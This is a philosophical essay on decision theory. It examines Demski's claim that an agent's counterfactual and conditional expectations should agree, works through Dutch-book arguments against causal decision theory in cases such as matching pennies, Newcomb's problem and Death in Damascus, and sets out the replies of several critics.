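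## The case that the agent's counterfactuals are at fault

Demski thinks an agent shouldn't have two different expected payoffs for the same action. If it knows it gets 0 whenever it shows heads, it should also expect 0 from showing heads.

This criticism needs a standard for judging counterfactuals. Demski says researchers have found it hard to state one mathematically and have mostly relied on intuitions about particular examples. He proposes two requirements.

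### Truth from truth, and no systematic corrections

One requirement for counterfactuals is that supposing something true should lead only to truths. Supposing that 2 + 2 is 4 should lead to ordinary mathematics, though supposing that it is 3 may lead to some strange alternative. Similarly, if an agent fully understands its decision problem and is going to show heads, its counterfactual for heads should give the result that showing heads actually has. This requirement extends to logic the property that statisticians call consistency.

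The payoffs in matching pennies meet this requirement in every round, because the side the agent shows always has a payoff of 0, which the agent receives. But when the agent chooses, it doesn't yet know which payoffs apply, so Demski needs a requirement for agents that are still learning.

He proposes that nobody should be able to correct an agent's counterfactuals systematically. He models this on the standard that a logical inductor's beliefs have to meet. Demski states the idea loosely, but for an agent that faces the same problem many times, we can make it more exact by looking only at the rounds in which the agent takes some action a:

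Average of (counterfactual expectation for a − payoff received) → 0

Each time the agent shows heads in matching pennies, it expects about 1/2 but gets 0. The average gap is about 1/2, and it doesn't shrink with more rounds. Anyone can correct the agent's estimates by subtracting 1/2 from each, and the agent would then accept the opt-out of 1/4.

One could object that this requirement is unnecessary for a learning agent. On this view, a Bayesian agent can do no better than act well on average across the situations its initial beliefs allow, so those beliefs are in effect the problem it faces. Demski replies that acting well on average guarantees nothing about any particular situation, and that a logical inductor has no initial beliefs that could play this role. He also notes that his requirement doesn't force an agent to open scary doors.

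A causalist can answer that, if the opponent has already put down its coin, 1/2 is the correct average for heads over all the rounds. The estimate seems wrong only if we ignore the rounds in which the agent showed tails, where heads would have won. On this view, a counterfactual can be true even if it is not a forecast of the agent's score.

Suppose a drug would cure half of all patients, but a clinic always happens to give it to the other half. The drug's average effect is real, although nobody the clinic treats recovers. If the clinic could choose patients at random, it should keep buying the drug, but if it can't change whom it treats, it should spend the money on something else. The matching-pennies agent is like a clinic that can't change whom it treats, because heads loses whenever the agent shows it. The causalist is right that the average is 1/2, but the agent can't get that average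 by playing. Demski's requirement therefore seems more convincing as a claim about which figure an agent should use than as proof that the agent has a false belief about the coins.

### When the two expectations must agree

Demski also argues that, under certain assumptions, a rational agent's counterfactual expectation for each action equals its conditional expectation, but he doesn't conclude that we should forget about counterfactuals. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had described CDT as a special case of EDT in which the agent's action is independent of the other things it cares about. Demski more often thinks of EDT as a special case of CDT in which every correlation that remains once the agent accounts for what it knows is also causal.

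His argument uses a causal graph with separate nodes for the agent's decision and its action. The decision is a choice of mixed strategy, such as "show heads with probability 0.9", and the action is the side the agent then shows. Demski makes four assumptions:

1. The causal structure is compatible with the agent's probabilities, so CDT and EDT are both working on the same problem.
2. The agent explores, so every action has a probability above zero.
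3. The agent knows its own mixed strategy.
4. Nothing except the decision influences the action. Demski calls this implementability, because it means that the agent's randomising works as intended.

A graph with three nodes shows why these assumptions make the expectations equal. The nodes are the decision D, the action A and the payoff. Arrows run from D to A, and from both to the payoff. D affects the payoff directly because the opponent can foresee the agent's strategy, but not the outcome of its randomising.

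Suppose the agent has adopted either "mostly heads", which shows heads 90% of the time, or "mostly tails", which shows tails 90% of the time. The opponent puts down the side that the strategy favours, and the agent wins 1 if the coins differ. Showing heads therefore wins only if the strategy is "mostly tails". If the agent doesn't know its strategy and gives each an even chance, then:

U(heads) = P(mostly tails) = 0.5

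V(heads) = P(mostly tails | heads) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.1

The values differ because showing heads is evidence that the strategy is "mostly heads". If the agent already knows that its strategy is "mostly heads", showing heads tells it nothing more about the strategy. Both rules then value heads at 0 and tails at 1. In general, let d stand for a possible strategy:

CDT: U(A) = Σ P(d) × (expected payoff from A given d)

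EDT: V(A) = Σ P(d | A) × (expected payoff from A given d)

An agent that knows its strategy gives that strategy a weight of 1 in both sums, so the sums are equal. Exploration ensures that P(d | A) is defined. Implementability ensures that the action isn't evidence about anything that affects the payoff, apart from the action's own effects.

An agent that knows it is playing "mostly heads" would rather show tails, so the strategy is unstable. Mixing at even odds is stable against this opponent, and showing either side is then worth 1/2 under both rules. Demski admits he hadn't proved that a stable strategy always exists, and that the argument would be trivial if none did. He credits Jessica Taylor with showing that this level of self-knowledge is possible. She devised a version of EDT that can assign values to actions of zero probability.

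Self-knowledge can make EDT behave like CDT. Suppose an EDT agent in Newcomb's problem knows that it will take one box, except for a 1% chance of exploring by taking both. The predictor can foresee the agent's strategy but not its exploration, so it fills the opaque box. The agent then gets $1,000,000 if it takes one box and $1,001,000 if it takes both, so EDT favours taking both. Once the agent changes its strategy, the predictor leaves the opaque box empty, and taking both is still better by $1,000. For a similar reason, an EDT agent with this self-knowledge won't cooperate with a copy of itself that uses different random numbers. Demski regards this as a very strong form of the tickle defence, in which the agent's knowledge of its strategy replaces the tickle.

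### Opponents that foresee the randomising

A perfect predictor seems to violate implementability, because the agent's action and the opponent's coin must both depend on something other than the decision, such as the state of the agent's random-number generator. The action is then evidence about the coin even if the agent knows that it randomizes at even odds, so CDT and EDT disagree again.

Demski thinks a graph of this kind gets the causal structure wrong. He would make the opponent's coin an effect of the agent's action, even though the opponent put its coin down first. Setting the action to heads then sets the opponent's coin to heads too, so CDT also values heads at 0.

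| What the opponent foresees, when the agent mixes at even odds | How the graph treats the opponent's coin | CDT value of heads | EDT value of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| The strategy only | Effect of the decision | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| The strategy and the randomising | Effect of something that also influences the action | 1/2 | 0 |
| The strategy and the randomising | Effect of the action | 0 | 0 |

Demski redraws the graph because the agent has to learn what depends on what, and whenever it tries the other side, the opponent's coin changes too. This is a good reason for the agent to expect 0, but a weaker reason to say that its action physically causes the opponent's coin to show heads. A causalist will say that the agent has drawn the wrong conclusion from its experiments.

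Demski has also suggested a general rule, which he calls the law of logical causality. If learning about an event would change the probability an agent gives to its own action, the agent must treat that event as an effect of the action. Under this rule, Death's location and the contents of a perfect predictor's box are effects of the agent's choice. A smoking gene need not count as one, because an agent that already knows its own strategy may learn nothing about its action from the gene.

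Taylor raised a problem for implementability. Suppose two copies of a deterministic program are far apart and have the same information. A rational agent that is uncertain what either will do will still be sure that they will do the same thing. Each action is then evidence about the other, so Demski's approach seems to make each a cause of the other, which is impossible.

Demski replied that he had logical causation in mind, so a program should think of itself as controlling its perfect copy. That tells each copy how to reason about its own choice, but each would draw an arrow from its own action to the other's, and a single causal graph can't contain both arrows because they form a loop. Functional decision theory avoids the loop because its agents imagine changing the output of the program both copies run, rather than one copy's action. Taylor's example therefore seems to refute implementability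 as a description of what causes what, but not as advice about which changes an agent should imagine.

The law of logical causality also seems to fail in a version of the Troll Bridge puzzle, where an agent following it would treat the consistency of arithmetic as an effect of its own action. Demski agrees that this appears to cause trouble, but he suspects that the law is not justified in this puzzle. He calls his overall approach "far from watertight".

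### Does EDT still need causal reasoning?

If the two expectations agree, it may seem that an agent could use conditional probabilities and ignore causes. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, argues that it couldn't, using an example without a predictor. A computer usually works but sometimes freezes. Its owner knows nothing about repairing computers, and there is no repair shop nearby. The owner should leave the computer alone, for two reasons:

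- Leaving it alone won't change the probability that it works.
- Trying to fix it will lower that probability.

The owner can know both things without having exact probabilities. But Vassend argues that EDT can't represent them together, because the overall probability that the computer works is an average over what the owner might do. Suppose the computer works with probability 0.9 if the owner leaves it alone and 0.5 if the owner tries to fix it. If the owner is 80% likely to leave it alone, the overall probability is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. Learning that the owner leaves it alone raises this to 0.9, which contradicts the first reason.

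CDT can use a causal graph of the computer that doesn't include the owner's choice. In Vassend's formal version, a system works when two of its parts are in the same state. One part normally influences the other, so they usually match. If someone forces the second part into a particular state, this connection breaks and the parts match only about half the time. Doing nothing leaves the graph and its probabilities unchanged.

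A defender of EDT can reply that the conditional probabilities are still 0.9 and 0.5, so EDT gives the right advice. Vassend answers that the owner got those figures by causal reasoning. If EDT may use any probabilities obtained that way, it can match all of CDT's verdicts, and the two theories no longer differ. He also finds it strange that an EDT agent can't forecast whether the computer will freeze simply from how often it has frozen before, because the forecast depends partly on what the agent expects to do.

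His proof that the two claims are inconsistent overlooks the case where the owner is certain to leave the computer alone. The overall probability is then 0.9, and both claims can be true. An agent with the self-knowledge that Demski assumes could come close to this. With a 1% chance of trying a repair, for example, the overall probability is 0.896.

The example also doesn't refute Demski's argument, because CDT and EDT give the same expectation for each option. It is a stronger objection to eliminating causal reasoning altogether, whereas Demski keeps the causal graph and asks that it agree with the agent's conditional probabilities.

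### Valuing an action on the assumption that one takes it

Demski notes that philosophers already had a similar argument for EDT. Fusco, in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, argues that an agent's probabilities for counterfactuals about its own acts collapse into ordinary conditional probabilities once it updates on the act. We can see why by using Demski's requirement that truth lead to truth. If the agent does show heads, then "if it showed heads, it would win" is true exactly when it wins. Therefore:

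P(it would win if it showed heads | it shows heads) = P(it wins | it shows heads)

Against a perfect predictor, both sides of this equation are 0. The agent may give the counterfactual a probability of 1/2 before choosing, but that probability has to fall to 0 when the agent learns that it is showing heads. According to Fusco, the collapse follows from assumptions that both classical causalists and their critics accept. It is a problem for any theory that evaluates actions using the probabilities of counterfactuals, such as Gibbard and Harper's or the one Hedden defends in *Counterfactual Decision Theory* (2023).

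A causalist could accept the equation but deny that the agent should use the later probability while it is still choosing. When the agent learns that it is showing heads, it gets evidence about a coin it can't see, so we should expect its probability of winning to change. The dispute is then about whether an agent should value each action using the beliefs it would have if it knew it was taking that action.

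Dorothy Edgington argued in 2011 for a causal theory that could deal with cases like the Psychopath Button and still recommend smoking when a gene causes both smoking and cancer. In her theory, the weight of each consequence C of an action A is the probability that A causally influences C, given that the agent does A. Mohajeri (2024) argues in *Conditional causal decision theory reduces to evidential decision theory* that this weighting always gives the same values as EDT.

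If an action brings about a consequence and the agent takes the action, the consequence happens. So Edgington's weight can't be higher than P(C | A), the weight that EDT uses. To show that it can't be lower either, Mohajeri describes each consequence in enough detail to include something the action causes, such as the pleasure in "a short life with the pleasure of smoking". He assumes that an action that causes part of a consequence influences the whole. On this assumption, smoking influences the consequence whenever the agent smokes and has a short life with that pleasure, so the two weights are equal. If a description doesn't include anything the action causes, we can add an effect that the agent doesn't care about, which doesn't change the action's value.

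A critic might deny that causing part of a consequence counts as influencing all of it, but Mohajeri has another argument that doesn't assume this. EDT's weights for an action add up to 1. Since none of Edgington's weights can be higher than EDT's, hers would add up to less than 1 if any were lower, and the result would not be a weighted average. Neither argument settles how to treat actions that may have no influence on the world, but Mohajeri counts even the absence of effects that an alternative would have had as an influence, so such actions may be rare.

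He uses a smoking example to show what this means in practice. A long life is worth 10, a short one is worth 0, and smoking adds 1 to either. Because of a gene, 60% of smokers and 20% of those who quit get cancer, which shortens their lives, although smoking itself is harmless. Under Edgington's formula:

Smoking: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 11 = 5

Quitting: 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 10 = 8

The theory therefore recommends quitting. Edgington had calculated 11 for smoking and 0 for quitting by considering only whether smoking shortens life and whether quitting lengthens it. Since neither does, her calculation treats smokers as certain to live long and quitters as certain to die early. Mohajeri points out that considering a different part of the consequences changes the value of smoking from 11 to 1. Edgington later told him that her calculation did not properly average the outcomes.

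Mohajeri presents the collapse as a failure of Edgington's theory, while Demski wants the two kinds of expectation to agree. The difference comes largely from what the agent knows about itself. Mohajeri's result applies even to agents that know nothing about why they smoke, so it includes EDT's advice to quit. In Demski's argument, the agent knows its own strategy, so its choice may provide no further evidence about the gene, in which case both rules would recommend smoking.

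### When earlier facts settle the choice

Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, uses EDT for some choices and CDT for others. He begins with a bet devised by Ahmed. The agent can raise its arm or keep it down, and is certain that the past and the laws of nature determine which it does. The payoffs depend on whether yesterday's state of the universe, together with the laws, guarantees that the arm stays down:

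| | Guaranteed to stay down | Not guaranteed to stay down |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the arm | $10 | −$1 |
| Keep it down | $1 | −$10 |

If the agent raises its arm, the past can't have guaranteed that the arm would stay down, so the agent loses $1. If it keeps its arm down, the past must have guaranteed this, so it wins $1. But CDT treats the past as outside the agent's control, so it assigns the first column the same probability p for both actions. Raising the arm is then worth 11p − 1 dollars and keeping it down is worth 11p − 10. CDT recommends raising the arm for every value of p because it counts the $10 payoff for doing so, which the agent can't win. The matching-pennies agent does the same when it counts the payoff of 1.

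Kment agrees with causalists that agents should hold fixed whatever their decisions don't affect, but he thinks CDT fails to do this in Ahmed's bet. If the past and the laws together rule out raising the arm, any world where the agent raises it must differ from ours in its past or its laws. On the standard theory of counterfactuals, the relevant world is one with a small violation of the actual laws. Kment thinks an agent should instead evaluate each action on the assumption that the facts it doesn't affect leave that action possible.

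If those facts certainly determine what the agent does, they leave an action possible only if the agent takes it. Kment's assumption is then equivalent to assuming that the agent takes the action, and his theory gives EDT's values. If the facts certainly leave every action possible, the assumption adds nothing, and his theory gives CDT's values. For an agent that is unsure, let M mean that the facts leave A possible, and let S mean that they settle whether the agent does A. Kment's value for A is:

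P(S | M) × V(A | S) + P(not S | M) × U(A | not S)

Here V is EDT's value and U is CDT's. In Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, if the agent begins by giving the opaque box an even chance of being full, the values are:

| The agent is certain that earlier facts | Value of one box | Value of both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| settle its choice | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| leave its choice open | $500,000 | $501,000 |

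The agent should therefore take one box in the first case and both in the second. If it is unsure, and gives EDT the same weight when evaluating each action, taking one box is better when that weight is above about 0.1%. This is because taking one box is worth $979,000 more under EDT, while taking both is worth only $1,000 more under CDT.

Kment discusses an objection about agents that are nearly determined. On his theory, an agent should take both boxes if it is certain that earlier facts give one of its options a 99.99% chance without settling its choice. If it became certain that they did settle the choice, it should take one box, although this seems a tiny change in its beliefs. Kment replies that the relevant probabilities also change abruptly. On the assumption that the facts leave taking one box possible, the probability that the opaque box is full jumps from 0.5 to 0.99. This explains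 how his theory produces the abrupt change in what the agent should do, but someone who finds that change implausible could take it as a reason to reject the assumption.

Other philosophers have tried to deal with such cases while keeping CDT. Sandgren and Williamson argue in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision* that agents should distinguish relevant counterfactuals from irrelevant ones. On Kment's account of their proposal, an agent can ignore "if I raised my arm, I would win $10" because the agent is certain that raising its arm and winning would violate the laws. Fusco defends CDT in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* by treating deterministic laws as a kind of predictor. Joyce argues that someone whose action is already determined has no real choice, and should deliberate on the assumption that the laws leave the options open. This would seem to mean that a deterministic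 program never has a real choice.

Kment criticises Sandgren and Williamson's proposal with a version of the bet that includes a coin tossed yesterday, which had a 60% chance of landing tails. Raising the arm wins $1 if the past guaranteed that it would stay down or if the coin landed heads. Keeping it down wins $1 if the past guaranteed that it would stay down and the coin landed tails. People who raise their arms win only if the coin landed heads, so they win 40% of the time, while those who keep them down win 60% of the time. Under CDT, raising the arm is still worth $0.40 more than keeping it down. Ignoring impossible results doesn't help, because either action can win or lose.

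For a deterministic program playing matching pennies, Kment's theory gives Demski's answer without making the opponent's coin an effect of the program's move. The program's code and inputs determine its move. Assuming they leave heads possible, the program shows heads, and an opponent that has correctly predicted this has also put down heads. The same reasoning applies to tails, so each side is worth 0 and the program should opt out.

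The two approaches give different answers if nothing settles the agent's choice in advance but the opponent still predicts it correctly 90% of the time. Kment's theory then agrees with CDT, so an agent that gives the opponent's coin even odds values each side at 1/2. He says Spencer and Wells's cases raise a different problem for CDT, which he doesn't claim to solve. Demski's requirement still applies, because the agent expects 1/2 but wins only 0.1 on average, and could correct its estimates by subtracting 0.4.

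## Whether the mismatch can be turned into a sure loss

A causalist can say that the matching-pennies agent makes no mistake when it values showing heads at 1/2 but forecasts that it will get 0, because the two figures are answers to different questions. Demski replies that if the agent values the same bet differently at different times, a bookmaker could sell it the bet at the higher value, buy it back at the lower one, and keep the difference whatever happens.

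Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book and mostly use the idea to defend the laws of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes someone who gives a logical truth a probability below 1. If that probability is 0.9, they will consider $0.90 a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true. Anyone who buys the ticket from them at that price is certain to gain $0.10.

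### A side bet in Death in Damascus

In 2019, Demski described his first Dutch book in *Dutch-Booking CDT*. A CDT agent in Death in Damascus has settled on even odds for each city and gives itself a 50% chance of survival in either. A bookmaker lets it add a side bet to whichever city it chooses. The bet costs 1 and pays 3 if the agent survives. Because the agent chooses the city and the bet in a single act, it uses the same probabilities for both. The bet therefore has an expected value of 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5, and the agent accepts.

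Before the agent sees anything new, the bookmaker then offers it another 0.5 now if it agrees to pay 3 should it survive. Now that the agent has chosen a city, it treats that choice as evidence of where Death is. It is sure that it will die and never have to pay the 3, so it accepts this deal as well.

| Bets the agent accepts | Total if it dies | Total if it survives |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
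| Side bet only | −1 | 2 |
| Later deal only | 0.5 | −2.5 |
| Both | −0.5 | −0.5 |

An agent that accepts both bets loses 0.5 whether it lives or dies. Foreseeing this doesn't help the CDT agent, because the bookmaker offers the later deal even to agents that refused the side bet, and the CDT agent knows it will accept that deal in any case. At even odds, the later deal alone is worth −1 and both bets together are worth −0.5, so adding the side bet still looks like a gain of 0.5. An EDT agent compares the figures for dying, refuses the side bet, and gains 0.5 from the bookmaker.

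With these prices, the agent accepts the later deal only if Death is right more than five times in six. Other prices work when Death is less reliable. If Death is right 60% of the time, a ticket that pays 3 on survival is worth at least 1.5 to the agent while it is choosing and 1.2 just after it has chosen. A bookmaker who sells the ticket for 1.4 and buys it back for 1.3 makes 0.1.

### The cosmic-ray case

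Alex Appel doubted that every difference between the counterfactual and conditional expectations can be turned into a sure loss. In a comment on *Dutch-Booking CDT*, Appel describes an agent that can go left for a payoff of 0 or right for −10. It prefers left and almost always goes left. When it does go right, the cause is nearly always a cosmic ray hitting its circuits, which lowers its payoff by another 1,000. The counterfactual expectation for going right is therefore −10, while the conditional expectation is about −1,010.

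A bookmaker who copies the earlier scheme has to get the agent to go right. Appel tries a bet that costs 1 and pays 12 if the agent goes right without being hit by a ray. Going right is now worth −10 − 1 + 12 = 1, so the agent prefers it. Going right is then no longer a sign of a malfunction, so the conditional expectation rises to equal the counterfactual one, which removes the disagreement the bet was meant to exploit. Appel concludes that Demski has a Dutch book for Death in Damascus but not for the general case.

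Demski answered by changing when the agent bets. He supposes that a ray has a one in a million chance of hitting the agent, and that the agent has a one in a billion chance of exploring. Before the agent decides, it can pay one millionth of a unit for a bet that pays 2 if it goes right and a ray has hit it. The bet is worth about two millionths, so the agent accepts. While deciding, it can receive a tenth of a millionth for agreeing to pay 2 in the same event. It accepts again because it is choosing to go left and sees no chance of having to pay. Any payments of 2 cancel, so the agent loses nine tenths of a millionth whatever happens.

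That is a tiny sum, and Demski accepts that the loss shrinks in proportion to the probability of the action. In *When is CDT Dutch-Bookable?* he asked readers what setting and assumptions would turn his sketch into a general theorem. His revised 2020 argument comes closer, but it is still informal, and he admits that some of its assumptions need a proper write-up.

### The contract of 2020

The revised argument applies to any action *a* that has a probability above zero and different values under the two rules. As before, U(a) is its counterfactual expectation and V(a) its conditional expectation. Let X be the payoff the agent gets from the original problem. If U(a) is the higher figure, the bookmaker offers this contract:

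If the agent takes *a*, the holder receives U(a) − X. If the agent takes any other action, the contract is void.

If X exceeds U(a), the holder pays the difference. If V(a) exceeds U(a), the bookmaker reverses the sign of the payoff, so the holder receives X − U(a). Just before the agent acts, the bookmaker sells it the contract for 2d. As the agent acts, the bookmaker offers to buy the contract back for d, so the agent can now take each original action and either keep the contract or sell it.

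Before acting, the agent treats its coming action like any other uncertain event. It expects to take *a* with probability P(a), and to get V(a) if it does, so:

Value of the contract before acting = P(a) × (U(a) − V(a))

This is above zero, so the agent will buy if d is small enough. While acting, it switches to counterfactual expectations. If it considers taking *a*, it expects X to be U(a), so:

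Value of the contract while taking *a* = U(a) − U(a) = 0

If the agent considers another action, the contract is void and also worth 0. Selling for d therefore looks better whatever it does, and it ends up d poorer.

When the learning agent plays matching pennies against a perfect predictor and its forecasts have settled, heads has a U of 1/2, a V of 0 and a probability of 1/2. The contract pays 1/2 if the agent shows heads and loses.

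| Moment | What the agent thinks the contract is worth | What it does | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before acting | 1/2 × (1/2 − 0) = 0.25 | Buys for 0.20 | −0.20 |
| While showing heads | 1/2 − 1/2 = 0 | Sells for 0.10 | −0.10 |
| While showing tails | 0, because the contract is void | Sells for 0.10 | −0.10 |

Over 100 rounds, the agent loses 10 on contracts and wins nothing from the game. If it had kept every contract, it would have paid 20 and collected 1/2 in each of the 50 rounds in which it showed heads, for a profit of 5. So given the agent's actual results, buying was sensible, and it lost money by selling. The defence that nobody could do better doesn't apply to this loss, because an agent that refused to trade would have ended with 0.

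The seller would lose by offering the same contract to an EDT agent, who would buy it, show heads, collect 1/2 and be 0.30 better off.

The contract works because it is void when the agent shows tails, so the bookmaker bets only on what happens when the agent actually shows heads. A causalist's estimate of 1/2 for heads is correct as an average over all rounds, so nobody could profit from a bet that also applied the payoff formula to the rounds where the agent showed tails.

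A far-sighted agent might not buy the contract, because it foresees selling it at half price. Oesterheld and Conitzer raise this problem for a similar plan, in which a seller lets buyers reverse a purchase for a small fee. The bookmaker can get round it, as in Death in Damascus, by making the later offer whether or not the agent has bought the contract. An agent without a contract would get 0.10 for promising to pay whatever the contract would have paid. While acting, it would see no cost in this and accept. Before acting, it foresees that accepting will leave it with 0.10 − 0.25 = −0.15 on average, while buying the contract first will leave it with exactly −0.10. It therefore buys, accepting a certain loss to avoid a larger expected loss from its own later choice.

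### Where the agent's uncertainty comes from

Alex Mennen, a commenter on LessWrong, objected that a deterministic agent needs some reason to give several actions a positive probability, and that the argument fails once we specify that reason.

Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem chooses both boxes but explores by taking one box 1% of the time. The predictor is right 99% of the time, even about exploratory choices. The opaque box is then full with probability 0.01 × 0.99 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0198, so taking one box has a counterfactual expectation of $19,800 and a conditional expectation of $990,000. The difference is $970,200, so a contract on taking one box is worth 0.01 × $970,200 = $9,702 beforehand. The bookmaker sells it for $2,000 and offers to buy it back for $1,000.

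The agent's preferred action is to take both boxes and sell. But this plan covers only the cases in which the contract is void anyway. If the agent can decide separately what to do when exploration overrides its choice, it will keep the contract in those cases, because it knows that the opaque box is then usually full. On average it gains:

−$2,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 + $9,702 = $8,692

So the bookmaker loses money. Another commenter made a similar point about an agent that buys insurance in case a seizure makes it press a harmful button. The agent might sell the insurance as part of choosing not to press, but a seizure could prevent both. The commenter suggested that CDT could treat the agent's decision as the action and the seizure as a chance event in the world. The cosmic-ray case has the same weakness, because Demski's bets produce a sure loss only if the agent still makes the second bet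 when a ray strikes.

Mennen also considers an agent that is unsure what it will do only because it expects to learn something before it acts. By the time it acts, its expectations have changed, and it need not sell a contract that refers to the old ones. If the contract instead refers to the expectations the agent will have when it acts, the contract has value only if the agent then takes an action that looks inferior. The agent knows it won't, so it refuses to buy the contract.

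Demski mainly answers that CDT is supposed to give advice to every agent, including those that don't always follow it. An exploring agent may escape the Dutch book, but only by ignoring CDT's advice about the contract when it explores. Mennen would deny that CDT gives this advice, because U(a) is the value of *a* as an intended action and doesn't apply to an accident. This objection seems right, and it makes exploration a poor basis for the argument.

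Demski's argument is better founded for agents that reason with a logical inductor, since they can be unsure of their next move without exploring. In matching pennies, whichever side of the coin such an agent shows is its preferred action, not an accident, and it sells the contract as part of that action. Its expectations may change slightly between the purchase and the move, but they stay close to 1/2, so a resale price of 0.10 is enough to make it sell. Mennen's objections don't apply to this case.

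Demski allows such an agent to be exploitable at first. Logical inductors also lose some money while they learn, but no bookmaker with limited computing power can exploit them forever. He therefore proposes that the two expectations should converge over many rounds for actions whose probability stays above some positive minimum.

An agent that is certain what it will do avoids the sure loss. If a CDT agent in Newcomb's problem is sure it will take both boxes, its counterfactual and conditional expectations for taking both are the same, $11,000 in the usual version. It disagrees with EDT only about taking one box, and it won't pay anything for a contract that it is sure will be void. Demski accepts this, but thinks a causalist who relies on it concedes a lot. If the two expectations must agree for the action the agent takes, a man in Death in Damascus can't go to Aleppo while giving himself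 an even chance of surviving there. Demski also thinks that realistic agents are seldom certain of their next action.

### Objections to the bets themselves

Demski's bookmaker needs only U(a), V(a) and P(a), all of which the agent knows, and makes the same offers whichever action the agent then takes. The agent's loss therefore doesn't depend on the bookmaker having inside knowledge. Such a loss would be unremarkable, since someone who knows how a match ended can win money from a perfectly rational person who doesn't.

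Demski argues that the agent learns nothing new between the two offers, so new information can't justify changing its mind about the contract. The agent may seem to learn what it is doing as it acts, but when it evaluates heads, it is only considering heads. Even if it did learn something, people who know they will want to sell at a loss whatever they learn shouldn't buy in the first place.

Appel's example shows that a bet can change the choice it is about. Another commenter objects more generally that buying a contract on an action may change how likely the agent is to take that action, so the bookmaker shouldn't use the old probability. Demski answers that Dutch books for ordinary probabilities leave out such effects too, and that the bookmaker can make the bets as small as necessary. A contract a thousandth of the size should not outweigh the agent's other reasons. He admits that this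 answer isn't completely convincing, and he makes an exception for actions that are exactly tied.

In matching pennies the two sides are close to a tie, so the exception matters. But the contract passes this test because, while acting, the agent values it at 0 for both heads and tails. Selling it adds 0.10 to both sides, so the agent has no reason to favour either. This also answers Appel's original difficulty, because in the cosmic-ray case the contract on going right adds nothing to the counterfactual value of going right, and the agent keeps going left.

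A more philosophical objection is that CDT is a theory of what to choose, not what to believe. On this view, a CDT agent has to choose as if heads will win half the time but doesn't have to believe it, so nobody should treat its values as betting odds. The commenter who raised this objection also noticed a problem with it, which is that buying and selling are choices too, so CDT applies to them. An agent showing heads can be quite sure that it will lose, and CDT will still require it to sell for 0.10 a contract that pays 0.50 if it loses. This is a serious difficulty for the causalist who separates values from forecasts, because the agent loses money even if all its forecasts are right.

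### Paying to avoid the two boxes

Oesterheld and Conitzer reach a sure loss by a different route. In their Adversarial Offer, a seller prices two boxes at $1 each and puts $3 only in boxes she predicted the buyer wouldn't buy. A CDT buyer expects to gain at least $0.50 from one of the boxes but loses $0.25 on average. Unlike the CDT agent in Newcomb's problem, he hands over money he could have kept by declining. Other people also have a reason to set up the situation, because the seller makes a profit on average from every sale.

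An average loss might not persuade a causalist, since the two sides disagree about which average matters. So Oesterheld and Conitzer add an earlier choice. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, the buyer can pay her $0.20 not to offer them, but he can't commit that day to refusing them on Tuesday.

On Monday, a CDT buyer foresees that he will buy a box on Tuesday. He treats that purchase as an event to predict, and people who make it lose $0.25 on average, so he pays $0.20 to avoid it. He is then certain to lose $0.20, although he could have kept his money by refusing on both days. The seller needs to be right about his Tuesday choice only 75% of the time, and she doesn't have to predict what he will do on Monday.

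An EDT agent who knew that it would follow CDT on Tuesday would also pay the $0.20, so the trouble doesn't come from using CDT on Monday. The seller doesn't need secret information either. Someone else could make the prediction and fill the boxes, and she could sell them without looking inside.

Defenders of CDT might say that nobody can predict them well enough. *When is CDT Dutch-Bookable?* prompted a proposal for a game that needs no predictor. Many CDT agents each choose "Sensible" or "Exceptional". Those who choose Sensible get $1. Then everyone who made the more popular choice loses $2, and everyone who made the less popular one gains $2. Agents that reason alike will tend to choose alike, and if all of them choose Sensible, each loses $1. But the organiser profits only if the agents are very similar. If 60 agents choose Sensible and 40 choose Exceptional, the organiser collects $120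 and pays out $140, losing $20. The commenter who suggested the game also thought that agents might learn to split evenly after enough rounds.

Another defence is that the buyer should pick a box at random so that the seller can't predict his choice. The seller can respond by removing the money from both boxes whenever she sees him toss a coin. Tossing the coin then causes the boxes to be empty, so CDT values a random purchase at about −$1. The buyer therefore chooses without the coin, and she can predict him again.

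### What Schwarz's version of CDT recommends

Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, denies that CDT leads to this loss. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the buyer uses the beliefs he has before deliberating. Schwarz prefers a version of CDT in which an option must still look best at the moment of choice. Once the buyer is about to take a box, he thinks that box is probably empty, so he can't rationally choose it. He can't rationally choose to take neither box either, because he would then expect both to be full, so he should stay undecided.

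The outcome depends on whether the predictor can foresee how his indecision will end. If she can't, he picks the box with the money about half the time and gains $0.50 on average. He has no reason to pay on Monday, and he does better than an EDT agent, who gets nothing. If she can, there is no stable choice and no stable state of indecision. Schwarz thinks buying nothing is intuitively better, though he would understand someone who held that rationality provides no guidance here. In that case, paying $0.20 could make sense for people who know they are inclined to do something foolish on Tuesday.

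Under this reply, CDT no longer recommends buying a box, but when the predictor is good enough it recommends nothing else either, because every option is unstable. A program whose source code the seller has read must still do something on Tuesday, and the theory would not help its designer decide what. The intuition that the program should buy nothing needs support from somewhere other than CDT's formula. A commenter on *Dutch-Booking CDT* made the related point that a CDT agent which treats being about to act as new evidence might keep reconsidering and never act.

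Schwarz finds a case from Gallow harder to explain away. The agent takes one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one (A for B, B for C, or C for A). A reliable predictor has foreseen which box the agent will end up with. She put $0 in that box, $100 in the next one, and a debt of $100 in the one before.

Suppose the agent has taken A:

| The predictor expected the agent to | Box A | Box B | Result of keeping A | Result of swapping for B |
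|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep A | $0 | $100 | $0 | $40 |
| Swap for B | −$100 | $0 | −$100 | −$60 |

Swapping is $40 better in both rows, so CDT recommends it, even once the agent is sure it will swap. If the predictor is perfect, a CDT agent always ends up with −$60. An EDT agent keeps its box and ends up with $0. Schwarz's stability requirement can't prevent the CDT agent's loss, since swapping is stable.

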